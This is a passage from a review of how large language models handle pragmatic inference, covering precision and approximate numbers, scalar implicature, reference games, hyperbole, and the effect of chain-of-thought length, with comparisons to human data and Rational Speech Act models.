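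Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, compared three models with 371 people who each read one of six such scenarios and rated the speaker on seven-point scales. Mühlenbernd ran each question on the models ten times and averaged the ratings. The human ratings showed ten statistically significant effects. Five were overall differences between precise and approximate speakers, such as higher competence ratings for precise speakers. The other five were interactions, in which precision helped more when the situation called for it.

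To test structure, Mühlenbernd checked whether each effect went in the same direction for the model as for people. To test magnitude, he divided the size of the model's effect by the size of the human one:

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{model}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{people}}|}$$

For an overall difference, Δ is the average rating of precise speakers minus that of approximate speakers. For an interaction, Δ is how much that difference changes between the two situations. The effect size ratio (ESR) is the model's Δ divided by the human Δ, so an ESR of 1 is a perfect match. If people rate precise speakers 0.5 points higher and a model rates them 1.25 points higher, the ESR is 2.5. The Calibration Deviation Score (CDS) is the average distance of the ten ESRs from 1, so lower is better.

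All three models got the direction of every effect right with every prompt, but the effects differed greatly in size. The table shows the models' CDS with the instructions people read and with three extended versions.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as people | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Plus an example of reasoning about wording | 0.35 | 0.72 | 2.09 |
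| Plus the speaker's knowledge and motives | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Both additions | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Gemini exaggerated most, often giving effects two or three times as large as people's. The example, in which someone says a meeting starts "at around 9", was meant to make models consider what else the speaker could have said, but it made Claude and Gemini worse overall. The prompt about knowledge and motives had the model list two or three possible reasons for the speaker's wording before giving a rating, and it brought both much closer to people.

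Mühlenbernd suggests that people may need both kinds of reasoning, because only the combined prompt improved every measure of magnitude for all three models. The evidence for this is weak. One of those improvements, in Claude's interactions, was only from 0.231 to 0.228, and for Gemini the prompt about motives alone worked much better than the combination. That prompt also asked for a "balanced social evaluation". A model could respond by moving its ratings towards the middle of the scale, which would shrink exaggerated effects without any reasoning about Jamie. Testing a prompt that asked only for balance would show how much of the improvement came from that instruction.

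The CDS also has a weakness, since it penalises exaggerating an effect more than showing none. A model that gave every speaker the same rating would have a ratio of zero for every effect and a CDS of 1. It would beat Gemini on three of the four prompts, even though precision had no effect on its ratings. The score is therefore useful only alongside the test of direction.

Exaggeration also appears with "even" and "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not much of a cook, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B rate the ability of the person described in each sentence from 1 to 5. The gap between the "even" and "only" ratings was 2.20 points for people and 3.58 for the model, which gave every "only" sentence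 the maximum rating on every run.

The problem also appears outside pragmatics. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises large replications of psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions. The effects were often larger in GPT-4 than in people.

### How strong is "strong"?

Averages can also hide how people's answers are distributed. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compared people's full distribution of interpretations with a model's, for sentences such as "Jack is strong". Jack plays in a fictional tug-of-war game where average strength is 50. Sixty people moved a slider to show how strong Jack had to be for the sentence to be true, and the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 assigned probabilities to thresholds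 from 0 to 100.

The model's distribution was significantly similar to people's for 17 of the 18 sentences that named a comparison group. In these, the model had to work out, for example, that "very strong for someone new to the game" refers to beginners, whose average strength was 30. The distributions were also similar for every description that used "strong" without negation. But among descriptions based on "weak" or "not strong", they were similar only for a control sentence about average strength, and the model generally set the threshold too high.

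"Significantly similar" is a modest standard. It means the two distributions were closer than they would be if their values were randomly rearranged along the scale. A distribution with a smooth peak in roughly the right place could meet this standard even if the peak were too narrow or too wide.

### Do people and models respond to the same causes?

Correlations with average human answers can't show whether models follow what makes an inference stronger or weaker, because test items differ in many ways. Hu and colleagues discuss the sentence "The movie started at 2:30". People would conclude that the movie did not finish at 2:30, but they would do so because movies take time, not because the speaker said "started" instead of "finished". A model could match people's answers here by knowing about movies, without being sensitive to the choice of word.

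A better test is to change one thing and keep the rest the same. In Mühlenbernd's data, only the word "about" or the situation changes, and the models' answers shift in the same direction as people's. This is fairly good evidence that these models respond to the same features as people. Results for other models and tasks are less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to wording that greatly altered the meaning. Model and human answers then diverged noticeably, even for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

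Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues applied this kind of test to implicature by adding a second remark. In one example, Bo offers to help and Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Her answer implies that Bo could buy them. Aya can cancel the implicature by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now, or strengthen it by suggesting that Bo go and ask.

On implicatures from recorded conversations, the best model, Qwen 3 32B in thinking mode, lowered its probability for the implied statement after 84 per cent of cancellations, while people's ratings fell after 92 per cent. But a model can lower its probability without having drawn the inference. When the researchers required both the initial inference and the later drop, the model's score fell to 40 per cent and people's to 72 per cent.

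GPT-5.4 hardly changed its answers. It kept its original answer 96 per cent of the time when the added remark was irrelevant, but updated correctly only 32 per cent of the time when the remark strengthened or cancelled the implicature. The method probably makes GPT-5.4 look more rigid than it is, because the researchers estimated its probabilities from only ten answers per question. If all ten answers were the same before and after a relevant remark, they counted a failure, even if the underlying probability had shifted.

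Success at cancellation can also be misleading. After "Some places nail them for tax", the cancelling remark was "I think they all do that now." That remark contradicts the implied statement, "not all places do", so a model could reject the statement by reading the remark alone.

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering also changes its inferences, often not in the way psychologists would predict from people. In some experiments, people under time pressure or with a memory task to perform became more willing to accept "Some elephants are mammals", which suggests they were less likely to read "some" as "some but not all". Researchers dispute what this shows about the effort involved. If thinking text gives a model something like extra time, more of it should produce more implicatures.

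Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found the opposite in most models. They asked models, for example, whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play, and varied only the amount of reasoning before the answer. In 30 of 40 open models, full-length reasoning weakened at least one of two inferences, from "some" to "not all" and from "or" to "not both". GPT-5 drew the "some" inference 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. But more reasoning often improved models' interpretation of indirect answers, and larger Qwen3 models became slightly more likely to infer "not good" from "adequate".

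Thinking instead strengthened the "some" inference in DeepSeek-V4, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 the direction of the effect depended on the answer format. The amount of thinking also mattered. With thinking limited to 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B drew the "some" inference 37 points more often than without thinking, as the comparison with people would predict. With no limit, it drew the inference 28 points less often than without thinking. A researcher who tested this model at only one setting might find a close match with the human average that disappears when the model thinks for longer.

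## Models as speakers and as partners in visual reference games

A listener in a reference game picks one of the objects on display, and can sometimes succeed through context or a lucky guess. A speaker usually has to compose a description. "The small pin", "the blue one" and "the pin on the left" might all work, as might many longer descriptions. A model could therefore interpret descriptions well and still write poor ones. Psychologists treat the two abilities as related but separate in people too. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, cite a study of more than 100,000 children in which understanding typically came before speaking and stayed ahead of it.

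### What people say when they describe an object

People follow the first half of Grice's maxim of Quantity, to say enough, much better than the second half, to say no more than that. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people said "the small blue pin" although "the small pin" would have been enough. People add an unnecessary colour much more often than an unnecessary size, and they do it more when the objects vary a lot. In one set of experiments, they added colour 27 to 28 per cent of the time in varied scenes and 4 to 10 per cent in plainer ones. They also mention colours that are unusual for the object. When only one banana is in view, almost everyone mentions its colour if it is blue, but no one does if it is yellow.

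A basic RSA speaker has no reason to add "blue" once "small" has singled out the pin, because the extra word adds length and no information. Degen and colleagues explain such redundant words by letting a word fit an object to some degree, instead of being either true or false of it. Suppose the objects are a small blue pin, a big blue pin and a big red pin. "Small" fits the small pin to degree 0.8 and the big ones to degree 0.2, because size is relative. "Blue" fits blue things to degree 0.99 and red things to degree 0.01, and the degrees multiply when a speaker combines the words. A literal listener who hears "small" picks the right pin with probability 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Adding "blue" raises this to 0.80, because it almost rules out the red pin.

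Adding a size is less useful than adding a colour. If the other two pins are both red, "blue" alone gives the listener a 0.98 probability of choosing the right pin, and "small blue" raises it only to 0.99. So a speaker can have good reason to add a colour but little reason to add a size, which matches how people describe things. A model that always gave the shortest sufficient description, or always listed every feature, would not match human descriptions.

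### An early comparison with RSA

Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, compared the scores that Llama 3 8B and an RSA speaker gave to the same descriptions. They took 2,940 games from the furniture part of TUNA, a dataset for studying descriptions. Each game had seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, colour, type and orientation. They listed the pieces in words in the prompt and asked the model to describe one of them as briefly as possible.

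Some of the candidate descriptions were the model's own most probable outputs. Jian and Siddharth built the others by combining features, from short ones such as "a green thing" to full ones such as "a large, grey chair facing forwards". Their RSA speaker divides the literal listener's probability by the length of the description:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid o) \propto \left(\frac{P_{L_0}(o \mid u)}{|u|}\right)^{\alpha}$$

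A description that fits two objects therefore scores higher than one that fits just the target only if it is less than half as long.

When a simple rule decided which descriptions were true, Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with RSA's, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.74. When Llama itself judged which were true, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.61. The rank correlations overstate the agreement, because many of the candidates described other objects in the game, and a model can get a good rank correlation just by putting true descriptions above false ones. Among the true descriptions, Llama tended to favour those that listed all the features over the shorter ones RSA preferred. It may partly have been copying, since a full description repeats the wording of the list in the prompt.

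Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that the model was a good pragmatic speaker, and they call their work an initial study. The study tested one small model from 2024 and had no human participants. Their RSA speaker also penalises every extra word, so it would give people a lower score for saying "the small blue pin". A model could therefore differ from the RSA speaker and still describe furniture as people do.

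### Describing objects in photographs

In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions on human listeners. Their dataset has 1,485 photographs, each with one marked object and five descriptions by people, three written and two spoken. They gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, the photographs with the object in a box and asked for a description that would let someone else identify it. Listeners then saw the photograph without the box and either clicked on the object or reported finding no match or several. They also marked which words had helped them.

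The table gives percentages. The last column covers only descriptions that singled out the object.

| Speaker | Object found | Found among others of its kind | Found when the only one of its kind | Words that didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 48 | 83 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 52 | 37 | 81 | 53 |
| InternLM-XComposer2, the best open model | 52 | 38 | 82 | 93 |
| People, writing | 89 | 88 | 91 | 7 |
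| People, speaking | 92 | 92 | 93 | 9 |

The models did fairly well when the target was the only object of its kind in the photograph, so they could usually recognise what they were describing. They did much worse when the listener had to tell the target from similar objects. GPT-4o's most common failure was a description that fitted several objects. For one photograph of a parade, a person wrote "The fire truck farthest from the camera", while one model's brief description was "Red fire truck".

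The models' extra words differ from the colours that people add, since listeners found few words in people's descriptions useless. Part of the difference may come from the set-up. Many of the models' descriptions began with "The object in the red box is", which could not help listeners who saw no box. But that opening is only a few words long, and the descriptions often ran to several sentences. Asking the models to be brief removed many useless words but also some useful ones, so GPT-4o's listeners found the object less often.

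In another test, Ma and colleagues used simple pictures in which "left", "smaller", "lighter" and "square" each identified the target. People often referred to the target's position, and they mentioned a feature more often as it became more noticeable. The researchers inferred the preferences of three LLaVA models from the models' probabilities. These models responded much less to how noticeable a feature was and often left out position.

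Automatic scores would have missed many of these problems. CogVLM scored best or nearly best on most measures that compare a description with human ones, but people found the object from only a third of its brief descriptions. A model playing the listener agreed with human listeners about two-thirds of the time. It found the object from only 64 per cent of people's descriptions, compared with about 90 per cent for human listeners.

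### Training a speaker on where listeners look

Rewarding a speaker model for words that help a listener can make it more concise. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried this with Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model. They first used eye-tracking recordings to train a copy of Molmo to predict where people look as they listen to descriptions of objects in photographs. They then trained the speaker with this simulated listener, which produced up to one gaze position for each word.

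Wright and Suhr compared several rewards. The one that led to the shortest descriptions scores each word by how much closer it brings the gaze to the target:

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_0}$$

Here *d*ₜ is the distance between the gaze and the target after word *t*, and *d*₀ is the distance at the start. Suppose the gaze starts 200 pixels from the target. If "man" brings it to 150 pixels and "pink" brings it onto the target, the two words score 0.25 and 0.75. Any later words score zero, or below zero if the gaze moves away.

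The finished speakers then described objects to human listeners.

| Speaker | Object found (%) | Average words | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 75.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze listener, reward if the gaze ever reaches the target | 80.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze listener, reward for moving closer | 75.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary listener model, reward for moving closer | 73.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
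| Ordinary listener model, reward only for success | 86.0 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People | 92.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The study's abstract reports the rise to 80.0 per cent and the fall to 4.0 words together, but they come from different speakers. Listeners found the object only slightly more often with the speaker that used 4.0 words than with Molmo before training, but they needed only a quarter of the words. The most successful speaker learnt only from whether the listener model found the object, and it became wordier.

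Most of the gain in brevity seems to come from rewarding words one at a time. When Wright and Suhr gave the same reward using an ordinary listener model that pointed at its best guess after each word, the descriptions were almost as short and nearly as successful. However, only the trained speaker that learnt from gaze moving closer relied mainly on position, as people do. In a check of 50 examples, training on gaze reduced redundancy but also produced more ambiguous descriptions. For one photograph, the untrained model wrote a long sentence about a bowl of sauce, the trained speaker wrote "Bottom-left", and a person wrote "bowl on bottom left".

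### Choosing a clue with a listener in mind

A model can also become a better speaker without further training by writing several descriptions and checking how a listener would interpret each one. *On the Same Wavelength?* tested this by having models write the clues in its game, where each clue has to convey a number from 0 to 100.

The researchers had the model generate 32 candidate clues and weighted each by how likely the same model, acting as the listener, was to recover the number. If *s* is the number and *u* the clue, then

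$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto P_{S_0}(u \mid s)\cdot P_{L_0}(s \mid u)$$

This differs from the standard RSA speaker because it starts from a speaker's preferences as well as a listener's interpretation. Suppose the model writes one clue with probability 0.6 and another with 0.2, but the listener recovers the number from the first with probability 0.1 and from the second with 0.4. Multiplying the two probabilities for each clue gives 0.06 and 0.08, so the second clue becomes more likely.

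The next table shows the average distance between listeners' guesses and the number for clues written by Qwen3 32B and by people. Lower is better.

| Source of the clue | Qwen3 32B as listener | People as listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Model, answering directly | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| Model, answering directly, with RSA | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Model, reasoning first | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| Model, reasoning first, with RSA | 6.8 | 11.6 |
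| People | 9.9 | 9.0 |

RSA helped with both kinds of listener, but testing with Qwen3 as the listener overstated the improvement. Qwen3 did better with the RSA clues than with people's, while human listeners did best with people's clues. Whenever a model chooses clues by checking them against its own interpretations, it may settle on ones that only another copy of the model would understand. The human clues also had an advantage, since the researchers had collected several for each number and seem to have used the one that worked best, so the figure of 9.0 is probably better than a typical person would achieve.

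One item asked for a clue to the number 60 on a scale from short to long. Answering directly, the model gave "Jeans", and people guessed 84 on average. After reasoning, it gave "Poem", and they guessed 20. With RSA, it chose "Novella", and they guessed 49. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59.

The same approach didn't make models more accurate as listeners. The researchers think this is because the models' guesses were already concentrated on a few values, which left RSA little to adjust.

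### Games that last several rounds

When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other, "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" soon becomes "the dinosaur". Later descriptions may make little sense to someone who missed the earlier rounds. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use the earlier rounds to interpret such descriptions. It used ten recorded games in which groups of people had described 12 tangrams (abstract figures made of geometric pieces) six times each. Four open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, read the descriptions and assigned probabilities to the 12 figures. People who had not played the games did the same task by choosing a figure.

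Tan and colleagues varied the amount, order and relevance of the earlier rounds in the prompt. With no earlier rounds, the models were only slightly better than chance (8 per cent). With rounds from the same game, their accuracy rose quickly to about 80 per cent. With rounds from other games, it reached only 30 to 50 per cent, although the figures and the task were the same. It was also low when the prompt included rounds from the same game but left out those about the figure in question. To do well, the models therefore needed to see what the players in that game had called that figure.

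Order mattered less than relevance. Models and people both generally did better with the original order than with a shuffled one, but only models also did better with the reversed order than with the shuffled one. Qwen became much less accurate in the later rounds, possibly because it struggled with long prompts.

Relevant context closed much of the gap in accuracy, but the comparison favours the models because their prompts gave the correct answer to every earlier round, while people learnt only whether their own choice had been right. After getting a figure wrong, people got it right the next time only about half the time, and the models usually did better than that. Even when the models were highly accurate, their accuracy on individual descriptions correlated only weakly with people's. With the rounds in their original order, the correlations were 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between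 two halves of the human group.

A model might also succeed without using the images, by finding a similar description earlier in the prompt and repeating the answer given there. Tan and colleagues tested this by removing the images. Most models got worse, so they had been using the images to some extent. But Llama 3.2 11B generally improved, which indicates that it had largely been matching text to text.

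Partners in a reference game have to create shorthand as well as interpret it. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents take turns as speaker and listener in a tangram game, and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. The models identified the right piece in 95.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 99.8 per cent for people. GPT-5 used about 59 tokens per turn and people about 7. People arrived at names like "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle".

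People also became briefer as they played. Near the end of a game, they used about 30 per cent as many content words per round as at the start, while GPT-5 still used about 90 per cent. Neither group was told to be brief. However, each piece had a two-letter label, and a game ended as soon as the speaker broke the rules by revealing one. GPT-5 pairs played 20 rounds on average and human pairs 78, so GPT-5 had fewer chances to shorten its descriptions. But people were already shortening theirs the second time they mentioned a shape, and GPT-5 hardly did.

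Wang and colleagues also tested whether partners developed a vocabulary of their own. They built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different games in which the speakers had described the same shape at a similar stage. If partners adapt to each other, real pairs should share more expressions than artificial ones. About one in five turns in the real human games contained a shared expression, and very few in the artificial pairs did. For GPT-5, 98 per cent of turns did in both real and artificial pairs. This is weaker evidence against adaptation than the lack of shortening, because with descriptions this long, almost any two turns about the same shape will share an expression, so real pairs could hardly score higher than artificial ones.

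### Judging an answer and producing one

Sieker and Zarrieß compared the two roles more directly by giving 14 models the same questions as speakers and as judges, though not in reference games. In the first of three tasks, a question assumed something false, like "How old is the current king of France?" The speaker had to reject the assumption, and the judge had to decide whether a given reply rejected it. In the second, the speaker chose between words such as "the" and "a" to complete a German sentence, and the judge decided whether the finished sentence was appropriate. In the third, the speaker completed a logical conclusion with a colour word, and the judge decided whether a conclusion followed.

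Many models scored higher as judges than as speakers, but some of the differences arise because a judge can often be right by guessing. Mistral-7B rejected 2 per cent of the false assumptions in one dataset as a speaker and judged 33 per cent of replies correctly, which is what random choice among the three labels would give. On the logic task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3 per cent as a speaker and 51 per cent as a judge, but guessing between true and false would be right half the time.

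The sentence task compares the two roles more fairly because both had two options. Qwen3-8B chose the right word 62 per cent of the time and judged sentences correctly 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 67 per cent at choosing and 92 per cent at judging. The gap between choosing and judging was widest where the sentence needed "the", because many models wrote "a" though they could recognise it as wrong.

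The strongest models often did not fit the pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but judged only 86 and 82 per cent of the sentences correctly. GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both roles on that task. On the logic task, GPT-4.1 did better as a speaker, and GPT-5 had perfect scores in both roles. In one dataset, GPT-4o rejected false assumptions slightly more reliably than it judged replies, but in the other it did much worse as a speaker.

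Some of the lowest scores show only that a program could not read the answers. On the logic task, it could read just 5 per cent of Claude's judgements. Claude also scored 5 per cent as a judge, so apparently all the readable judgements were right. Qwen3-14B scored zero as a speaker because none of its answers were readable. Olmo-2-13B had the largest gap on the sentence task, scoring 28 per cent as a speaker and 99 per cent as a judge, but the program could read only 38 per cent of its speaker answers.

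Sieker and Zarrieß did not test a group of people on all the tasks in both roles, so their results can't show whether people would have the same gaps. People don't always do better as listeners. In the text-only reference game, they chose the target much more often as speakers than as listeners.

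## Whether models reach the answer by reasoning about alternatives

On Grice's account, a listener who hears "some" infers "not all" by asking why the speaker didn't say "all". A model is human-like in this stronger sense if it also reaches its answers by considering what else the speaker could have said or meant. Choosing the right meaning isn't enough, because a model could have learnt that "some" usually goes with "not all" and apply that association without considering the speaker.

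A model's answers don't reveal its reasoning steps, but changing the available words can test whether the answers depend on the alternatives. In the game with the blue square, the blue circle and the green square, a listener who hears "blue" leans towards the blue square because the speaker could have said "circle" for the circle. If the rules no longer allow "circle", "blue" becomes the only true word for the circle, while the blue square could still be called "square". With α = 1, the Rational Speech Act (RSA) listener's probability for the blue square then falls from 3/5 to 1/3. If a model's answers didn't change, it would not be using the alternatives. Even if they did, it might be relying on a shortcut, such as avoiding any object that has a word that applies only to it.

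### A kettle for $10,000

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use what they know when they interpret a speaker. Someone who says a kettle cost $10,000 is probably exaggerating (hyperbole). Someone who says it cost $50 may mean roughly $50, while "$48" suggests the exact price. Linguists call this loose reading of round numbers the pragmatic halo.

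Kao and colleagues had explained both effects in 2014 with an extended RSA model. Their listener works out the price *s*, the speaker's feeling about it *a*, and the speaker's goal *g*, which may be to convey the price, the feeling or both:

$$P_{L_1}(s,a \mid u) \propto \sum_g P_{S_1}(u \mid s,a,g)\,P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(g)$$

Suppose a kettle costs either $50 or, with probability 0.001, $10,000. One buyer in ten would be annoyed to pay $50, and every buyer would be annoyed to pay $10,000. The speaker names one of these prices and is equally likely to want to convey the price or the annoyance. This example leaves out speakers who want to convey both. A speaker who wants to convey the price says "$10,000" only if it is true. "$10,000" is ten times as effective as "$50" at conveying annoyance, so an annoyed speaker with that goal says "$10,000" with probability 10/11, or about 0.91, whatever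 the kettle cost.

A listener who hears "$10,000" compares two explanations. An annoyed buyer who paid $50 has a weight of 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.91, or about 0.091. A buyer who really paid $10,000 has a weight of 0.001 × (1 + 0.91), or about 0.002. The listener is therefore about 98 per cent sure that the kettle cost $50 and the speaker thought this was too much. The halo arises because round numbers are easier to say, so a speaker has little reason to say "$48" unless the exact price matters.

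Tsvilodub and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the scenarios from the 2014 experiment, about kettles, watches and laptops. The models' estimates of each price's probability correlated with people's estimates at 0.89 to 0.93. Their estimates of how likely a buyer was to find each price expensive correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.97.

The models used this knowledge poorly when interpreting a speaker. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini took exaggerated prices literally more often than people did. Only Claude was consistently more likely to interpret higher stated prices as hyperbole. People slightly favoured exact readings for precise numbers, but all three models reversed this halo effect and strongly favoured exact readings for round numbers. People also thought a speaker who exaggerated a price was more likely to find it expensive than one who stated the same true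 price accurately. GPT-4o-mini hardly made this distinction, and Claude reversed it.

The researchers then put each model's own estimates of prices and feelings into the RSA formula. The formula's results correlated above 0.9 with people's answers, but at most 0.635 with the same model's direct answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. The response format is unlikely to fully explain the gap, since the models gave both their estimates and their interpretations as numbers from 0 to 1. But the formula supplies much of the reasoning, and the researchers fitted two of its parameters to the human answers. Running the formula with implausible prices would show how much the models' knowledge contributed.

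*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* also tests a prompt with a worked example, meant to make the models reason according to the formula. In the example, Anne says her new toaster cost $1,000. The reasoning covers what Anne might want to convey and how unlikely a toaster is to cost that much, and it ends with the conclusion that she is exaggerating because she is upset about the price. The paper's supplement reports versions with only part of this reasoning. The table shows correlations between the models' interpretations and people's.

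| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example with the full reasoning | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example about the speaker's goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example about typical prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA formula with the model's estimates of prices, feelings and word choice | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The full example helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini considerably but Claude very little. The example about typical prices worked best for all three, even though it left out the speaker's goals. A model can follow that example by moving its answer towards an ordinary price, without reasoning about why anyone would say "$10,000". The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the models had begun to reason as RSA describes.

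The last row also complicates the conclusion that the models failed only in applying their knowledge. The correlation was above 0.9 with the formula's own speaker, but fell to about 0.8 when the researchers replaced that speaker with the models' estimates of what a speaker would say. The models' estimates of how people choose their words may be less accurate than their estimates of kettle prices.

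### Readings that disappear as a model thinks

Written reasoning can move models towards the implied meaning or away from it, and Kou and colleagues cite earlier results of both kinds. In one study, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on indirect answers rose from 63 to 87 per cent when the prompt led it through Grice's maxims step by step. In another, on Korean, chain of thought seemed to encourage literal interpretations. Kou and colleagues themselves found that full-length reasoning makes most open models read "some" or "or" more literally, which raises the question of where in the reasoning this happens.

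Kou and colleagues tested this by cutting off a model's chain of thought after a set number of tokens and making it answer immediately. They asked whether a speaker who says, for example, "Some teenagers criticize Guy" believes that not all of them do. Qwen3-8B answered yes 35.8 per cent of the time with no reasoning, 52.0 per cent after 128 tokens, and 1.1 per cent after its full chain of thought. The pattern for "or" was similar. Kou and colleagues describe this as entertaining the richer reading ("some but not all" in this example) and then cancelling it.

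Other models differ in the first half of the pattern. In Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning, the rate showed no early rise but still fell later, from 61.5 to 9.0 per cent in Phi-4-reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 35.9 to 57.1 per cent and then fell to zero, but the researchers dropped about two-thirds of that model's traces because some of the forced answers were unusable.

The pattern also appears within single traces. In 67.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", at least one forced answer was "not all" and the final answer was literal. The rise and fall of the average is better evidence than this figure, because each trace had up to eight cuts. If each of eight cuts had an independent 13 per cent chance of producing "not all", about 67 per cent of traces would contain at least one such answer.

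Part of that fall may come from a greater tendency to answer "no". When Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic answers by 22.7 percentage points, though from almost zero. In a version with three options in place of a simple yes or no, thinking still lowered the rate of pragmatic answers for "some" by 34 points. So the shift towards literal readings is real, but the yes/no figures may exaggerate it.

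One of the traces shows that a model can mention the relevant alternative without drawing the inference. The model had to decide whether "Some elephants are mammals" describes the facts well. It wrote that all elephants are mammals and that "some" might not be the most precise word, but also that "some" is still true if all are. It had not settled on an answer when the researchers cut off its reasoning, and it then answered yes. The model used the stronger word, "all", to check whether it entails "some". A listener reasoning as Grice described would have asked why a speaker who knew the facts would choose the weaker word.

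That listener should also consider what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only some of them. A panel of annotators judged 24 of these and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and fine whenever the speaker had not. Most models' answers changed little between the two situations. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's differed by 4.2 percentage points. The open model gpt-oss-120b did far better, with a gap of 84.0 points at low reasoning effort, but this shrank to 62.5 at high effort. Most of these models therefore seem to reach "not all" more by associating it with the word "some" than by reasoning about what the speaker knows.

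Training can change how often a model reads "some" as "not all". The base version of OLMo-3 did so 75.6 per cent of the time without writing any reasoning. After fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, the rate fell to 39.7 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 41.0 to 85.9 per cent after training on another model's reasoning.

How the reasoning begins also affects the answers. Kou and colleagues started Qwen3-8B's chain of thought with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, what the words strictly entail, or working carefully. The next table shows the results, in per cent, on a smaller set of questions.

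| Qwen3-8B | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" | Indirect answers understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 29.5 | 37.4 | 76.5 |
| No thinking mode, but told to reason step by step | 10.3 | 6.1 | 75.4 |
| Full thinking | 0.0 | 1.0 | 83.5 |
| Full thinking, opening on careful work | 2.6 | 1.0 | 77.5 |
| Full thinking, opening on strict entailment | 9.0 | 4.0 | 78.9 |
| Full thinking, opening on the speaker's intention | 12.8 | 15.2 | 78.2 |

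The opening about intention partly restored the lost inferences, but for "some" it did only slightly better than the opening about entailment, and results varied a lot between runs. The effect was much clearer in Qwen3.5-9B, which took "some" to imply "not all" 1.3 per cent of the time with ordinary thinking, 5.1 per cent with the opening about entailment and 44.9 per cent with the opening about intention.

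### Building the alternatives into the procedure

Researchers can also make sure that alternatives play a part by writing the procedure themselves. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes one such approach, called SAGE. Program code fixes the steps, a language model proposes and evaluates alternatives, and the code selects an answer from the results.

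One SAGE system interprets sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", which suggests an unusual killing because the speaker avoided the simpler "killed". The system considers a typical and an unusual situation. For each, GPT-3.5 writes three natural descriptions and judges whether any is simpler than the speaker's sentence. If so, the code rules that situation out, since the speaker would have used the simpler description. It then chooses the more likely remaining situation. On 15 stories, the system gave the expected interpretation about 80 per cent of the time, both for roundabout sentences and for plain ones. GPT-3.5 with a single prompt almost always chose the typical situation, which was correct only for the plain sentences.

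The gain shows that comparing alternatives can produce an inference that the model misses when asked directly. It provides little evidence about whether people also compare alternatives, because the answer key came from linguistic theory. The system was also sensitive to the wording of the prompt for judging simplicity, which the researchers had tuned during development.

Another system describes an object so that a listener can tell it from up to eight others. GPT-3.5 proposes descriptions, checks which objects each one fits, and adds detail until a description fits only the target. With four or eight other objects, this worked better than a single prompt. But the system often kept adding detail after finding a sufficient description, because GPT-3.5 had not identified it as sufficient.

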